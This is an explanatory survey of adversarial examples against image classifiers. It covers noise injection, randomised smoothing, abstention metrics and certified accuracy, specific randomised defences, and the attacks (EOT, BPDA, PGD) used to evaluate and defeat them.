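# Noise injection and randomised smoothing against adversarial examples, and the problem of abstention

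## Adversarial examples, random noise and the option not to answer

Noise injection and randomised smoothing are two ways of protecting a machine-learning model against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. In noise injection, the defender adds random numbers to the input or to the model's internal calculations, so that an attacker cannot predict exactly what the model will compute. In randomised smoothing, the defender runs the model on many noisy copies of one input and takes the most common answer. This vote comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size could have altered the result. When the vote is close, however, the standard procedure returns no answer, and the input has to be handled some other way.

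A classifier in a car might sort photographs of road signs into classes such as "stop" and "speed limit". An attacker can make it misread a stop sign without hiding the sign. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an attack in which researchers evaded a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Other changes are too faint to see. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces a well-known picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after such a change.

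Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example", although NIST traces similar attacks on spam filters back to 2004. They looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a network f return a class l of their choosing:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r inside the permitted brightness range.

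An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine, which worked for every network and image they tried. A fairly large share of the altered images also fooled networks that they had trained separately, with different settings or on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Researchers have not settled on a cause. Anderson and colleagues list several candidates, including memorisation of the training data and reliance on the surface statistics of images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the problem for the network design most common in image recognition.

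### Measuring a small change

The usual formal definition of an adversarial example uses a distance between inputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call x′ an adversarial example for a natural input x if the distance between the two is at most some small number ε and the model misclassifies x′. The set of all inputs within distance ε of x is the perturbation ball around x. A claim that a defence withstands changes "of size ε" applies to every point in that ball.

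Two distances dominate the literature. If δ is the list of changes to the individual pixels, then

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²) and ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|).

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. In a grey image of four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, brightening every pixel by 3 gives an ℓ2 norm of √(9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 6 and an ℓ∞ norm of 3. Brightening a single pixel by 6 also gives an ℓ2 norm of 6, but an ℓ∞ norm of 6. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 norm of 6 may therefore make either change, while one limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 4 may make only the first.

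An attacker can concentrate an ℓ2 budget on a few pixels of a photograph or spread it over many. For images whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. Stickers make far larger changes. One that alters a thousand pixel values by 200 steps each has an ℓ2 norm of about 25. Carlini and colleagues accept that such norms match real threats poorly, but defend their use on the ground that a model which fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

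### Attackers and defences

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A query-only attacker, usually called a black-box attacker, can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be a full set of confidence scores or just the predicted class. This restriction gives the defender limited protection. According to NIST, recent query-only methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries, and an attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge and use the resulting adversarial examples against the real target.

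Defenders are supposed to plan for the white-box case, in which the attacker knows how the model and its defence work. Carlini and colleagues borrow this rule from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the method and keep only a small, replaceable key secret. They also insist on testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the particular defence, because a defence that stops an existing attack may only disrupt how that attack works and leave the model vulnerable to others.

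That demand arose because empirical defences had often failed. A defence is empirical if its only support is tests in which people attacked the model and did not succeed. Such tests can reveal adversarial examples but cannot show that none exist, so a stronger attack may find some later. NIST cites one team that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated thirteen published defences. The most durable empirical defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels.

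A certified defence supplies a proof about a particular input. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021), a certifier outputs 1 if it can prove that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the perturbation ball, and 0 otherwise. Many certifiers sometimes fail to prove robustness that holds, so an output of 0 does not mean that an adversarial example exists. A valid certificate holds whatever method the attacker uses, which *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) treats as the crucial difference from empirical defences. But it covers only changes inside the stated ball, and *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) judges provable defences often impractical because of the computation they need. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) credits adversarial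 training with the strongest empirical robustness and randomised smoothing with the best worst-case guarantees.

### Why noise might help

Networks tolerate random changes far better than crafted ones. Szegedy and colleagues measured the difference on small images of handwritten digits, with brightness again running from 0 to 1. Crafted changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. One of their small networks made no errors under random noise of 0.1, while crafted changes of 0.058 made it misclassify every image.

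The direction of a change to an image matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" of the input space that random sampling around an image rarely hits. If that is right, adding random noise to an adversarial example should often move it out of its pocket. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that large random changes "drown out" small crafted ones.

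The noise is normally Gaussian. The defender adds to each pixel value a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation of that curve, σ, is the noise level. The noisy copies of a stop sign photograph form a cloud of points around the original. An attacker who alters the photograph slightly moves the whole cloud slightly. The two clouds overlap almost entirely, so a model that classifies most of the first as "stop" must also classify most of the second as "stop".

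Noise hides crafted changes of roughly the size of σ, but changes several times larger get through. This protection is easy to overrate because the noise is so large in total. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 194. That distance is spread over 150,528 independent directions, however, and in the one direction the attacker has chosen, the noise has a standard deviation of just 0.5. A crafted change of length 1 therefore moves the cloud by two standard deviations, which is a large shift.

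### An obstacle or a proof

Defenders have used this noise for two purposes. One family of defences uses it to obstruct the attacker. The model draws fresh noise each time it runs, sometimes inside its inner layers, and answers from that single noisy run. Even a white-box attacker knows only the distribution of the noise, not the next draw. Carlini and colleagues regard fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, since the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the model. A fixed random offset would not qualify, because anyone could work it out from a few outputs. How much the unknown draw hinders an attacker can only be found by experiment, and no theorem limits what a patient attacker can do.

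The other family uses noise as the basis of a proof. The ordinary model becomes the base classifier, and a new smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often under noise. The probability of that class is the top-class probability, p_A. Together, p_A and σ give a certified radius, the distance within which no change to the input can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the noise level and the method. *Position* notes that all the changes come before the input layer and after the output layer, so the defender does not have to redesign the network.

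The families differ in how the defender uses the noise. Cohen and colleagues mention two earlier proposals, by Liu and colleagues (2018) and Cao and Gong (2017), that resembled smoothing but lacked proofs.

### Two signs, two votes

Suppose the car's system makes 100 noisy copies of a photographed sign and runs the base classifier on each. For one sign, the classifier labels 90 copies "stop" and 10 "speed limit". For another, the split is 55 to 45. A system that relied on a single noisy run would misread the first sign about one time in ten and the second nearly half the time. A majority vote over the 100 copies gives "stop" for both signs.

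The first result is much more reliable than the second. The vote shares, 0.90 and 0.55, are estimates of p_A from samples of 100. If the base classifier were evenly divided on a sign, more than a third of such samples would split 55 to 45 or wider, but almost none would split 90 to 10. The sample for the second sign therefore doesn't show clearly which class is ahead, and if the system answers anyway, it may return a class that the smoothed classifier would not choose.

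The second result is also easier for an attacker to reverse, because it takes six changed votes rather than 41. Running 10,000 copies instead of 100 would solve the sampling problem, since a split of 5,500 to 4,500 leaves no doubt about the leader. But the lead would be the same proportion of the votes, so the certified radius would still be small, and the answer "stop" would be guaranteed only against slight tampering. This raises the question of whether the system should answer at all for the second sign. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues allows it to abstain by applying a statistical test to the vote counts and returning no class when the leader is not clearly ahead.

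### Counting refusals

A system abstains when it withholds a prediction for an input, and a fallback then handles that input instead. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the driver take over from a road-sign reader. They also consider switching to a simpler but sturdier model, or stopping a vehicle when its obstacle detection fails.

Systems abstain for different reasons. In the setting that Lorenz and colleagues study, the system abstains whenever it cannot certify a prediction for a distance fixed in advance. Under that rule, even the sign with the 90-to-10 vote could be left to the driver if its certified radius fell short of that distance. Some empirical defences instead try to detect tampering and reject inputs that look suspicious, without any proof.

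The terms for measuring abstention come from older work on selective classification. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g(x) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average value of g, or the share of inputs that get an answer, and the abstention rate is 1 minus coverage. Researchers measure the error rate on the answered inputs alone, and they can usually lower it by reducing coverage.

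Work on certified defences uses a stricter measure, certified accuracy. At radius r, this is the share of all test inputs that the system answers correctly with a certified radius of at least r, and an abstention counts as a failure. If a system tested on 1,000 signs abstains on 50, misreads 38 and reads 912 correctly, 700 of them with a certified radius of at least 0.5, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 70%.

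| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Coverage | 950 / 1,000 | 95% |
| Accuracy on answered signs | 912 / 950 | 96% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |

Either figure could be reported truthfully, the 96% by a vendor or the 70% by a critic. The gap between accuracy and certified accuracy can be similarly wide in real classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, one of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers had 67% accuracy but 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

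*Robust Privacy* (2026) points out that an input without a certificate has no radius to report, so leaving such inputs out would overstate what the system can guarantee. Counting refusals as failures avoids this, but it also lowers measured accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) separated abstentions from wrong answers in smoothed classifiers, and its results suggested that abstentions might be the larger cause of lost accuracy. The two kinds of failure have different consequences on the road. A car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit may drive into a junction, while one that abstains hands the decision to a driver, who may not be paying attention.

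## Noise layers inside a neural network

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using weights fixed by training and sends the results, called activations, to the next layer. In a convolution layer, the weights form small filters that slide across the image. One run from image to answer is called a forward pass. A defender can add noise to the image, the activations or the weights, and the choice affects how much noise the network tolerates and what anyone can prove about the result.

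### Random Self-Ensemble

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, put a noise layer before every convolution layer. Each noise layer takes the convolution's input x and outputs x + ε, where every entry of ε is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. The first noise layer acts on the image itself, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1, and its noise had a standard deviation of 0.2. All later noise layers used 0.1. Larger values made the network more robust against strong attacks but less accurate under weak ones.

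Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a labelled image at random.
2. Draw new noise for every noise layer.
3. Run the noisy network and compute the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label.
4. Work out how each weight affects the loss with that noise in place, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

At test time the network makes several forward passes over the same image, each with new noise. It adds up each class's probabilities across the passes and returns the class with the highest total. The result can differ from a majority vote. If three passes give "stop" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and "speed limit" the remainder, the totals are 1.7 and 1.3 and the answer is "stop", although "speed limit" had the higher probability in two of the three passes. Liu and colleagues used 50 passes but found that accuracy on unaltered images stopped improving after about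 10.

Random Self-Ensemble takes its name from the ensemble, an older technique in which a developer trains several networks and combines their answers. Storing a hundred copies of AlexNet, an early image classifier, would take 24 gigabytes, but Random Self-Ensemble stores only one set of weights and gets a different network from each draw of the noise.

Step 4 improves single noisy networks, but the final answer comes from their average. Liu and colleagues showed that this mismatch between training and testing is harmless for the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. Suppose two passes give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their losses average 1.20, but the averaged probability is 0.5, which has a loss of only 0.69. The average of the losses can never be lower than the loss of the average (an instance of Jensen's inequality), so training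 lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction.

The method needed noise during both training and testing. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Liu and colleagues took a conventionally trained network and added noise only at test time. Its accuracy fell to about 20% without any attack, compared with 10% for random guessing. Its filters had adapted to clean inputs, and each noise layer added to the error passed on by earlier layers. When they instead trained with noise and removed it for testing, accuracy dropped at lower attack strengths than with the full method.

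### Noise as a penalty on steepness

Random draws may hinder an attacker, but training with noise also changes the weights themselves. Liu and colleagues describe that change with the Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply a function can rise or fall. For a loss ℓ it is the smallest number L such that

|ℓ(x) − ℓ(x̃)| ≤ L ‖x − x̃‖ for every pair of inputs x and x̃.

If the Lipschitz constant L is 5, moving the image a distance of 0.1 can change the loss by at most 0.5. When L is small, an attacker therefore can't change the loss much by making a small change to the image.

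Their argument approximates the loss near zero noise by a slope term and a curvature term. Averaged over the noise, the slope term vanishes, because pushes in opposite directions cancel out. What remains is

average noisy loss ≈ clean loss + (σ²/2) · Tr(H),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise and Tr(H), the sum of its diagonal entries, measures total curvature. Liu and colleagues then assume that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and replace Tr(H) with the Lipschitz constant. On this account, training with noise is the same as ordinary training plus a penalty on L, and σ sets the size of the penalty.

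The replacement is the weak step in the derivation because a penalty on curvature does not directly limit slope. A straight ramp has no curvature, however steep it is. The losses of real networks are also not convex, and the approximation holds only for very small noise, whereas a standard deviation of 0.2 is a fifth of the brightness range. The derivation does support the looser claim that noisy training discourages sharp bends in the loss around the training images. Any such protection is in the weights, so it would remain even if an attacker knew every random draw.

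### How well it did against attacks

Liu and colleagues tested the method with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

c · g(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂²,

where g falls as the network comes closer to an error. A larger c makes the attack accept larger changes. The attacker knew about the noise, and the researchers adjusted the attack's objective to account for it. The table gives the accuracy they claimed at the time on CIFAR-10, using a common network design called VGG16.

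| Defence | c = 0.01 | c = 0.03 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 8.9% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training with a one-step attack | 27.0% | 9.8% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Noise on training images, capped activations | 75.1% | 47.9% | 20.7% | 13.5% |
| Random Self-Ensemble | 90.0% | 86.1% | 67.2% | 34.8% |

Adversarial training looks useless here because this version was trained only against a weak, one-step attack. A version that used a stronger, multi-step attack slightly outperformed Random Self-Ensemble but took about ten times as long to train.

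Averaging 50 passes improved accuracy by about 8 percentage points over a single pass when the attacks were weak. Once the average ℓ2 change exceeded 0.93, a single pass did better. Liu and colleagues suspect that most noisy versions of the network were wrong by then, so a single pass had some chance of being right while the average had almost none.

Later figures were much lower. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2021) lists Random Self-Ensemble at 40.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping the total change to the image within a fixed limit. The two results are compatible because PGD was allowed to make larger changes. It could change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to 8 of the 255 brightness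 steps, a total ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74. Liu and colleagues had reported that the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only about 20% of images at an average distance of 0.21, roughly an eighth as far.

### Learning how much noise to add

Liu and colleagues set the amount of noise by hand, but in Parametric Noise Injection, which He, Rakin and Fan proposed in 2019, the network learns it during training. The network draws a random number from a fixed normal distribution and multiplies it by a strength parameter. Multiplication is differentiable, so the strength can be adjusted along with the weights to reduce the loss. The noise can be added to activations or weights.

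Training on clean images alone would tend to shrink the noise strength towards zero, since noise usually raises the loss. Parametric Noise Injection therefore relies on adversarial training, where noise may lower the loss instead. Learn2Perturb, a 2020 extension, replaces the single strength with a set of strengths and alternates between updating the noise and updating the network. Both methods need extra computation to generate adversarial examples throughout training.

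### Noise aimed in particular directions

Eustratiadis and colleagues pointed out that these methods disturb each activation independently, although some combinations of activations matter far more to the answer than others. Their network adds noise once, just before the final layer. If f(x) is the list of activations at that point, the output is

h(x) = W(f(x) + z) + b, with z drawn from a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ.

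The network learns the noise's covariance matrix, which describes how strongly the noise varies in each direction. To draw the noise, the network multiplies a vector of independent random numbers by a learned triangular matrix.

They justify the design with a theorem for two classes, where the final layer has a single list of weights w and the sign of the score decides the answer. The noise adds a random amount to the score, with standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). Noise at right angles to w has no effect on it. If an attack can move the noise-free score by at most Δ, then

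increase in the probability of error ≤ Δ / √(2π wᵀΣw).

An attack that shifts a bell curve by Δ moves a strip at most Δ wide across zero, and the curve is never taller than 1/√(2π wᵀΣw). The attack therefore raises the chance of error by at most Δ times that height. With Δ = 1 and a standard deviation of 4, this is about 10 percentage points.

The theorem bounds the damage an attack can do, but not the errors the noise itself causes. Enough noise would bring the bound close to zero but reduce the classifier to guessing. Training therefore balances the usual classification loss against a term that rewards noise aligned with the weights, and a separate penalty keeps the weights from growing indefinitely.

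The researchers trained on clean images only. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network was 93.3% accurate on clean images and 3.9% accurate under PGD. Independent noise raised accuracy under PGD to 55.9%, and noise that could point in any direction raised it to 71.4%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. When they trained the network first, then froze the weights and learned the noise, accuracy under PGD was only 41.6%, so much of the benefit depended on the weights and noise adapting to each other. The attack averaged its calculations over 50 noise draws, a countermeasure that the next section explains.

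| Defence | Where the strength of the noise comes from | Adversarial training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Self-Ensemble | Set by hand | No | 87.5% | 40.0% |
| Parametric Noise Injection | One learned strength | Yes | 87.2% | 49.4% |
| Learn2Perturb | Many learned strengths | Yes | 85.3% | 56.1% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | Learned, varies by direction | No | 93.2% | 71.4% |

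These claims date from 2021 or earlier and are for CIFAR-10, and the first row comes from a different network design. The researchers' own results also cast doubt on the last row. At the same budget of 8 steps, the Square attack, a query-only method that changes small square patches at random, left 49.0% of images correctly classified, while a strengthened white-box PGD left 71.2%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the PGD figure overstates the defence. Eustratiadis and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign, but they ruled it out by comparing PGD with an attack that changes only a few pixels.

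The Square result is also strange. Accuracy was 51.7% at a budget of 1 step and still 48.8% at 16 steps. One possible explanation is chance. If an attack queries a randomised classifier often enough, the noise will sometimes cause a misclassification with little help from the attack.

Here, averaging 10 noise draws at test time lowered accuracy under PGD from 71.4% to 68.8%, the opposite of the effect Liu and colleagues reported for multiple passes. The theorem concerns a single noisy answer, and averaging reduces the randomness the limit depends on.

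### Replacing activations instead of disturbing them

In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) inserted one Random Spiking layer after the first convolution. The layer keeps each activation with probability p and otherwise replaces it with a number drawn uniformly from between the layer's smallest and largest values. Basing the range on these values matters because noise of a fixed size might have little effect on large activations or overwhelm small ones. The method generalises dropout, a common training technique that sets random activations to zero.

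When a spike replaces an activation, the value no longer depends on the earlier layers, so those layers receive no training signal through it. Ge and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they moved the spikes deeper into the network. Deeper spikes reduce the training signal to more of the network and leave fewer layers after them to correct the errors they introduce.

On CIFAR-10, spiking raised the error rate on clean images from 4.4% to 5.6%, with the answer averaged over 10 passes. The Carlini–Wagner attack then needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.32 to make the network output a chosen class, up from 0.17, and adding adversarial training raised that to 0.39. The improvement is modest, since Ge and colleagues treated only changes above 1.0 as too visible to count. On handwritten digits, spiking alone gave no improvement (2.06, against 2.12 without it).

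They also wanted to make separately trained networks differ more, so that an attacker who trains a substitute learns less about the target. To test this kind of defence fairly, they proposed an attacker who trains many substitutes, looks for changes that fool eight of them at once and checks these changes on other substitutes before using them.

Two related defences use randomness without adding noise. Random resizing scales the image to a random size and pads the edges. Stochastic activation pruning deletes activations at random, mostly small ones, and scales up the rest. Liu and colleagues had already listed both among the defences that white-box attackers could bypass.

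### Input, activations or weights

Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, compared adding noise to the input, to the weights and to both. They tested these defences on VGG19, a large pretrained network, using 35,104 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. They used six attacks to generate the adversarial examples. To the researchers' surprise, input noise alone did best overall.

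The network kept more than 99% of its clean accuracy with input noise of 2.46 brightness steps, but it could tolerate weight noise of only about 0.0005 at that accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, 2.46 steps is about 0.01, a twentieth of the noise that Liu and colleagues added to the image alone. This difference explains why noise worked here without retraining but ruined their network.

Weights in one network can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so the same noise may drastically change a small weight but barely affect a large one. Potdevin and colleagues also tried noise proportional to each weight, taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of the network. With enough copies, this performed nearly as well as input noise but required much more computation.

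The comparison favours the defences because the researchers made all their adversarial examples against the undefended network and only then switched the noise on. Several of the attacks search for the smallest change that fools the network, which leaves an image barely on the wrong side of the boundary between classes, where almost any disturbance may push it back. The results show which noise best disrupts finished adversarial examples, but not which would withstand an adaptive attack.

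Some differences between noise locations do not depend on the test. Input noise is in the same units as the attacker's change, so a defender can compare them directly, and the certificates of randomised smoothing depend on that comparison. By the time a change reaches an inner layer, earlier layers may have magnified it many times, and training can make the activations larger until noise of a fixed size hardly matters. A convolution applies the same filter at every position in the image, so a single draw of weight noise produces related errors across the whole image, whereas input noise disturbs each pixel separately.

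### Attention noise with a certificate

A designer can get a proof of robustness from noise in the inner layers only by limiting how much those layers can magnify a change. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, tried this with HyCAS, a design that replaces every convolution with three parallel streams and blends their outputs. One stream removes fine detail from the activations, another uses ordinary filters, and the third uses filters drawn at random.

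The researchers rescale the filters so that each convolution has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, meaning it cannot increase the distance between two inputs. They then multiply each activation by 1 + M, where M is a random mask with entries between 0 and 1. They call this attention noise, after the network components that give more weight to some activations than to others. Since the mask can at most double an activation, each stream has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2.

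If an input change of length r also shifts each of the whole network's class scores by at most 2r, the network's answer can be certified. The change can lower the leading class's score by at most 2r and raise the runner-up's by at most 2r, so the answer cannot change while r is less than a quarter of the gap between them. A gap of 2 therefore guarantees a radius of 0.5. Dhar and colleagues also compute an ordinary smoothing certificate from Gaussian noise on the input. That certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so a user would need to know which of the two produced the answer.

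The margin certificate has two problems. The first is that ten blocks in a row, each able to double a distance, could together magnify it 1,024 times. The researchers scale down the final scores to bring the overall limit back to 2, but this shrinks the gap and the certified radius by the same factor. The second is that their proof requires masks that do not depend on the image, but their appendix computes them from the current activations before adding noise. If the masks do vary with the image, the proof does not establish the limit of 2.

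On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, Dhar and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 56.7% at radius 0.5, compared with 43.4% for plain smoothing and 51.4% for the best earlier method they tested. Their ImageNet comparison appears to contain an error. It gives plain smoothing 48.7% at radius 0.25 and nothing at radius 0.5, but Cohen and colleagues had reported 49% at radius 0.5 for a comparable classifier.

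The attack tests used adversarial training and two recent standard attacks: APGD, a version of PGD that tunes its own step size, and AutoAttack, a fixed set of several attacks. On chest X-rays with a budget of 8 steps, accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.6% under APGD and to 86.9% under AutoAttack. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy fell from 89.1% to about 74% under both.

A loss of less than one point is remarkably small, and the test procedure may partly explain it. In the published set-up, the noise draws stay fixed while the attack builds its adversarial example, and the network is then tested on that example with new draws. An attack tuned to one set of draws can fail on another even if the network is no more robust. Dhar and colleagues themselves note that attackers have often beaten earlier randomised defences by averaging over the internal noise.

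The design is also slow. On ImageNet-sized images, a forward pass took 4.6 milliseconds through a standard network and 68.3 through the HyCAS version. The certificates in these experiments typically used 100,000 passes per image, which at that speed would take almost two hours if run one after another.

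## How attackers average out the noise

A white-box attacker usually builds an adversarial example by following the gradient, the list of slopes that show how the loss changes with each pixel. PGD uses only the signs of these slopes, and at each step it brightens every pixel with a positive slope and darkens every pixel with a negative one, all by the same small amount. If the defence draws new noise on every forward pass, the slopes differ from pass to pass. Each slope from a single pass is the average slope plus an error specific to that draw, and these errors make the attack move many pixels the wrong way. The attack may then fail, and a developer who runs no other test will measure high accuracy for a network that is as vulnerable as before.

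In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call these gradients stochastic and group them with other effects that make adversarial examples harder to find but no less common.

### Averaging over many draws

Attackers deal with the noise through expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique that Athalye and other colleagues had introduced in 2017. The attacker aims at the average output under noise instead of any single noisy output. If t is a random transformation of the image x, such as adding Gaussian noise, and f is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, then

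∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · [∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(t_k(x))].

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate this gradient by running the network k times with new noise each time and averaging the results. Because the draws are independent, the variance of the error falls by a factor of k and its standard deviation by √k.

Suppose the average slope for one pixel is +1 and a single draw adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5.

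| Draws averaged (k) | Variance of the error | Standard deviation | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 74% |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 98% |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If they all behaved like this pixel, a step based on one draw would move about 1,780 of them the right way and 1,290 the wrong way, achieving 16% of what a step based on exact slopes would. Averaging 25 draws would raise that to 68% but take 25 times the computation.

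### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits each defence's developers had set for attackers.

Three of the defeated defences used randomness at test time. One of them, stochastic activation pruning, had been tested only with a single step along a single gradient. When Athalye and colleagues averaged 10 gradients at each of many steps, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a budget of 8 brightness levels.

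The developers of random resizing tried a stronger attack that looked for one change that worked across a small, fixed set of sizes and paddings. It left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the fixed-set attack had overfitted to that set. When they drew new sizes and paddings throughout the attack, accuracy fell to 0.0%. The published test of HyCAS is open to the same objection.

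The third defence rebuilt images in random ways, for instance from patches of clean photographs. Some of its operations have no usable gradient, so averaging alone was not enough. Athalye and colleagues ran these operations normally on the forward pass, but computed the gradient as if they had left the image unchanged. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Combined with EOT, BPDA made the network output the attacker's chosen class every time.

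Randomness also makes an attack harder to score, because a single wrong answer may be luck. Athalye and colleagues therefore also applied a strict rule, under which an attack succeeded only if the network misclassified the image in all 10 runs. Random resizing still had 0% accuracy, and activation pruning had less than 10%. *Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that evaluations typically average 10 to 30 draws, and recommends that attackers use enough draws to approximate the long-run average before claiming success.

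Adversarial training, which uses no randomness at test time, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget of 8 steps. Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test has gone wrong, including an attack that gains little from a larger budget. The Square attack on weight-covariance alignment showed this pattern.

Defenders often answer that averaging makes attacks require more computation. *MOAT* (2026), which protects image classifiers against inputs designed to slow them down, still argues that EOT greatly increases the computation an attacker needs and that a rounding operation makes gradients less reliable. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected the argument about computation in 2018. They consider two defences equally robust if an attack succeeds equally often against both, even if it takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other. BPDA was designed to get around operations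 such as rounding.

### Small steps also average

Four years later, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that attackers had rarely needed EOT. They reran earlier attacks on five randomised defences with the original code, but used one draw per step and adjusted only the number and size of the steps. The table shows the three defences from the 2018 study. With averaging, the attacks had succeeded on every image.

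| Defence | Gradient calculations with averaging | Gradient calculations without | Success without averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random image rebuilding | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |

Attacks without averaging succeeded on 98.4% and 96.1% of images against the two newer defences. A defence that rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way did no better. Attacks using 50 gradient calculations per image fooled the network every time, whether they took 50 steps with one random draw each or 10 steps with five draws each.

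In the earlier pixel example, if an attacker takes 25 small steps with one draw each and the slope barely changes along the way, the wrong moves largely cancel and the pixel ends up on the right side of its starting point 79% of the time. A single step based on the average of 25 draws goes in the right direction 84% of the time, so the attacker loses little by skipping the averaging.

EOT began to help when the noise was large. Gao and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers on ImageNet with changes far larger than any certified radius. At σ = 0.5, attacks towards a chosen class succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of 10 noise draws each, but on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

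### The cost of retraining on noise

If the noise is large, the defender has to retrain the network until its answers no longer depend on the noise. Gao and colleagues argue that this removes the protection, because noise cannot affect an attack if the network gives the same answer with or without it.

They prove it for a simple case. The input is a single number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the best classifier checks whether x is above zero. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Retraining moves the classifier's cut-off from 0 to 1 to compensate, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining randomness. With σ = 1 and an attacker who can shift x by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

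| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where noise gives a small gain that retraining removes. In the last column, noise lowers accuracy under attack from 69.1% to 60.9%, because the classifier now makes more mistakes even without an attack.

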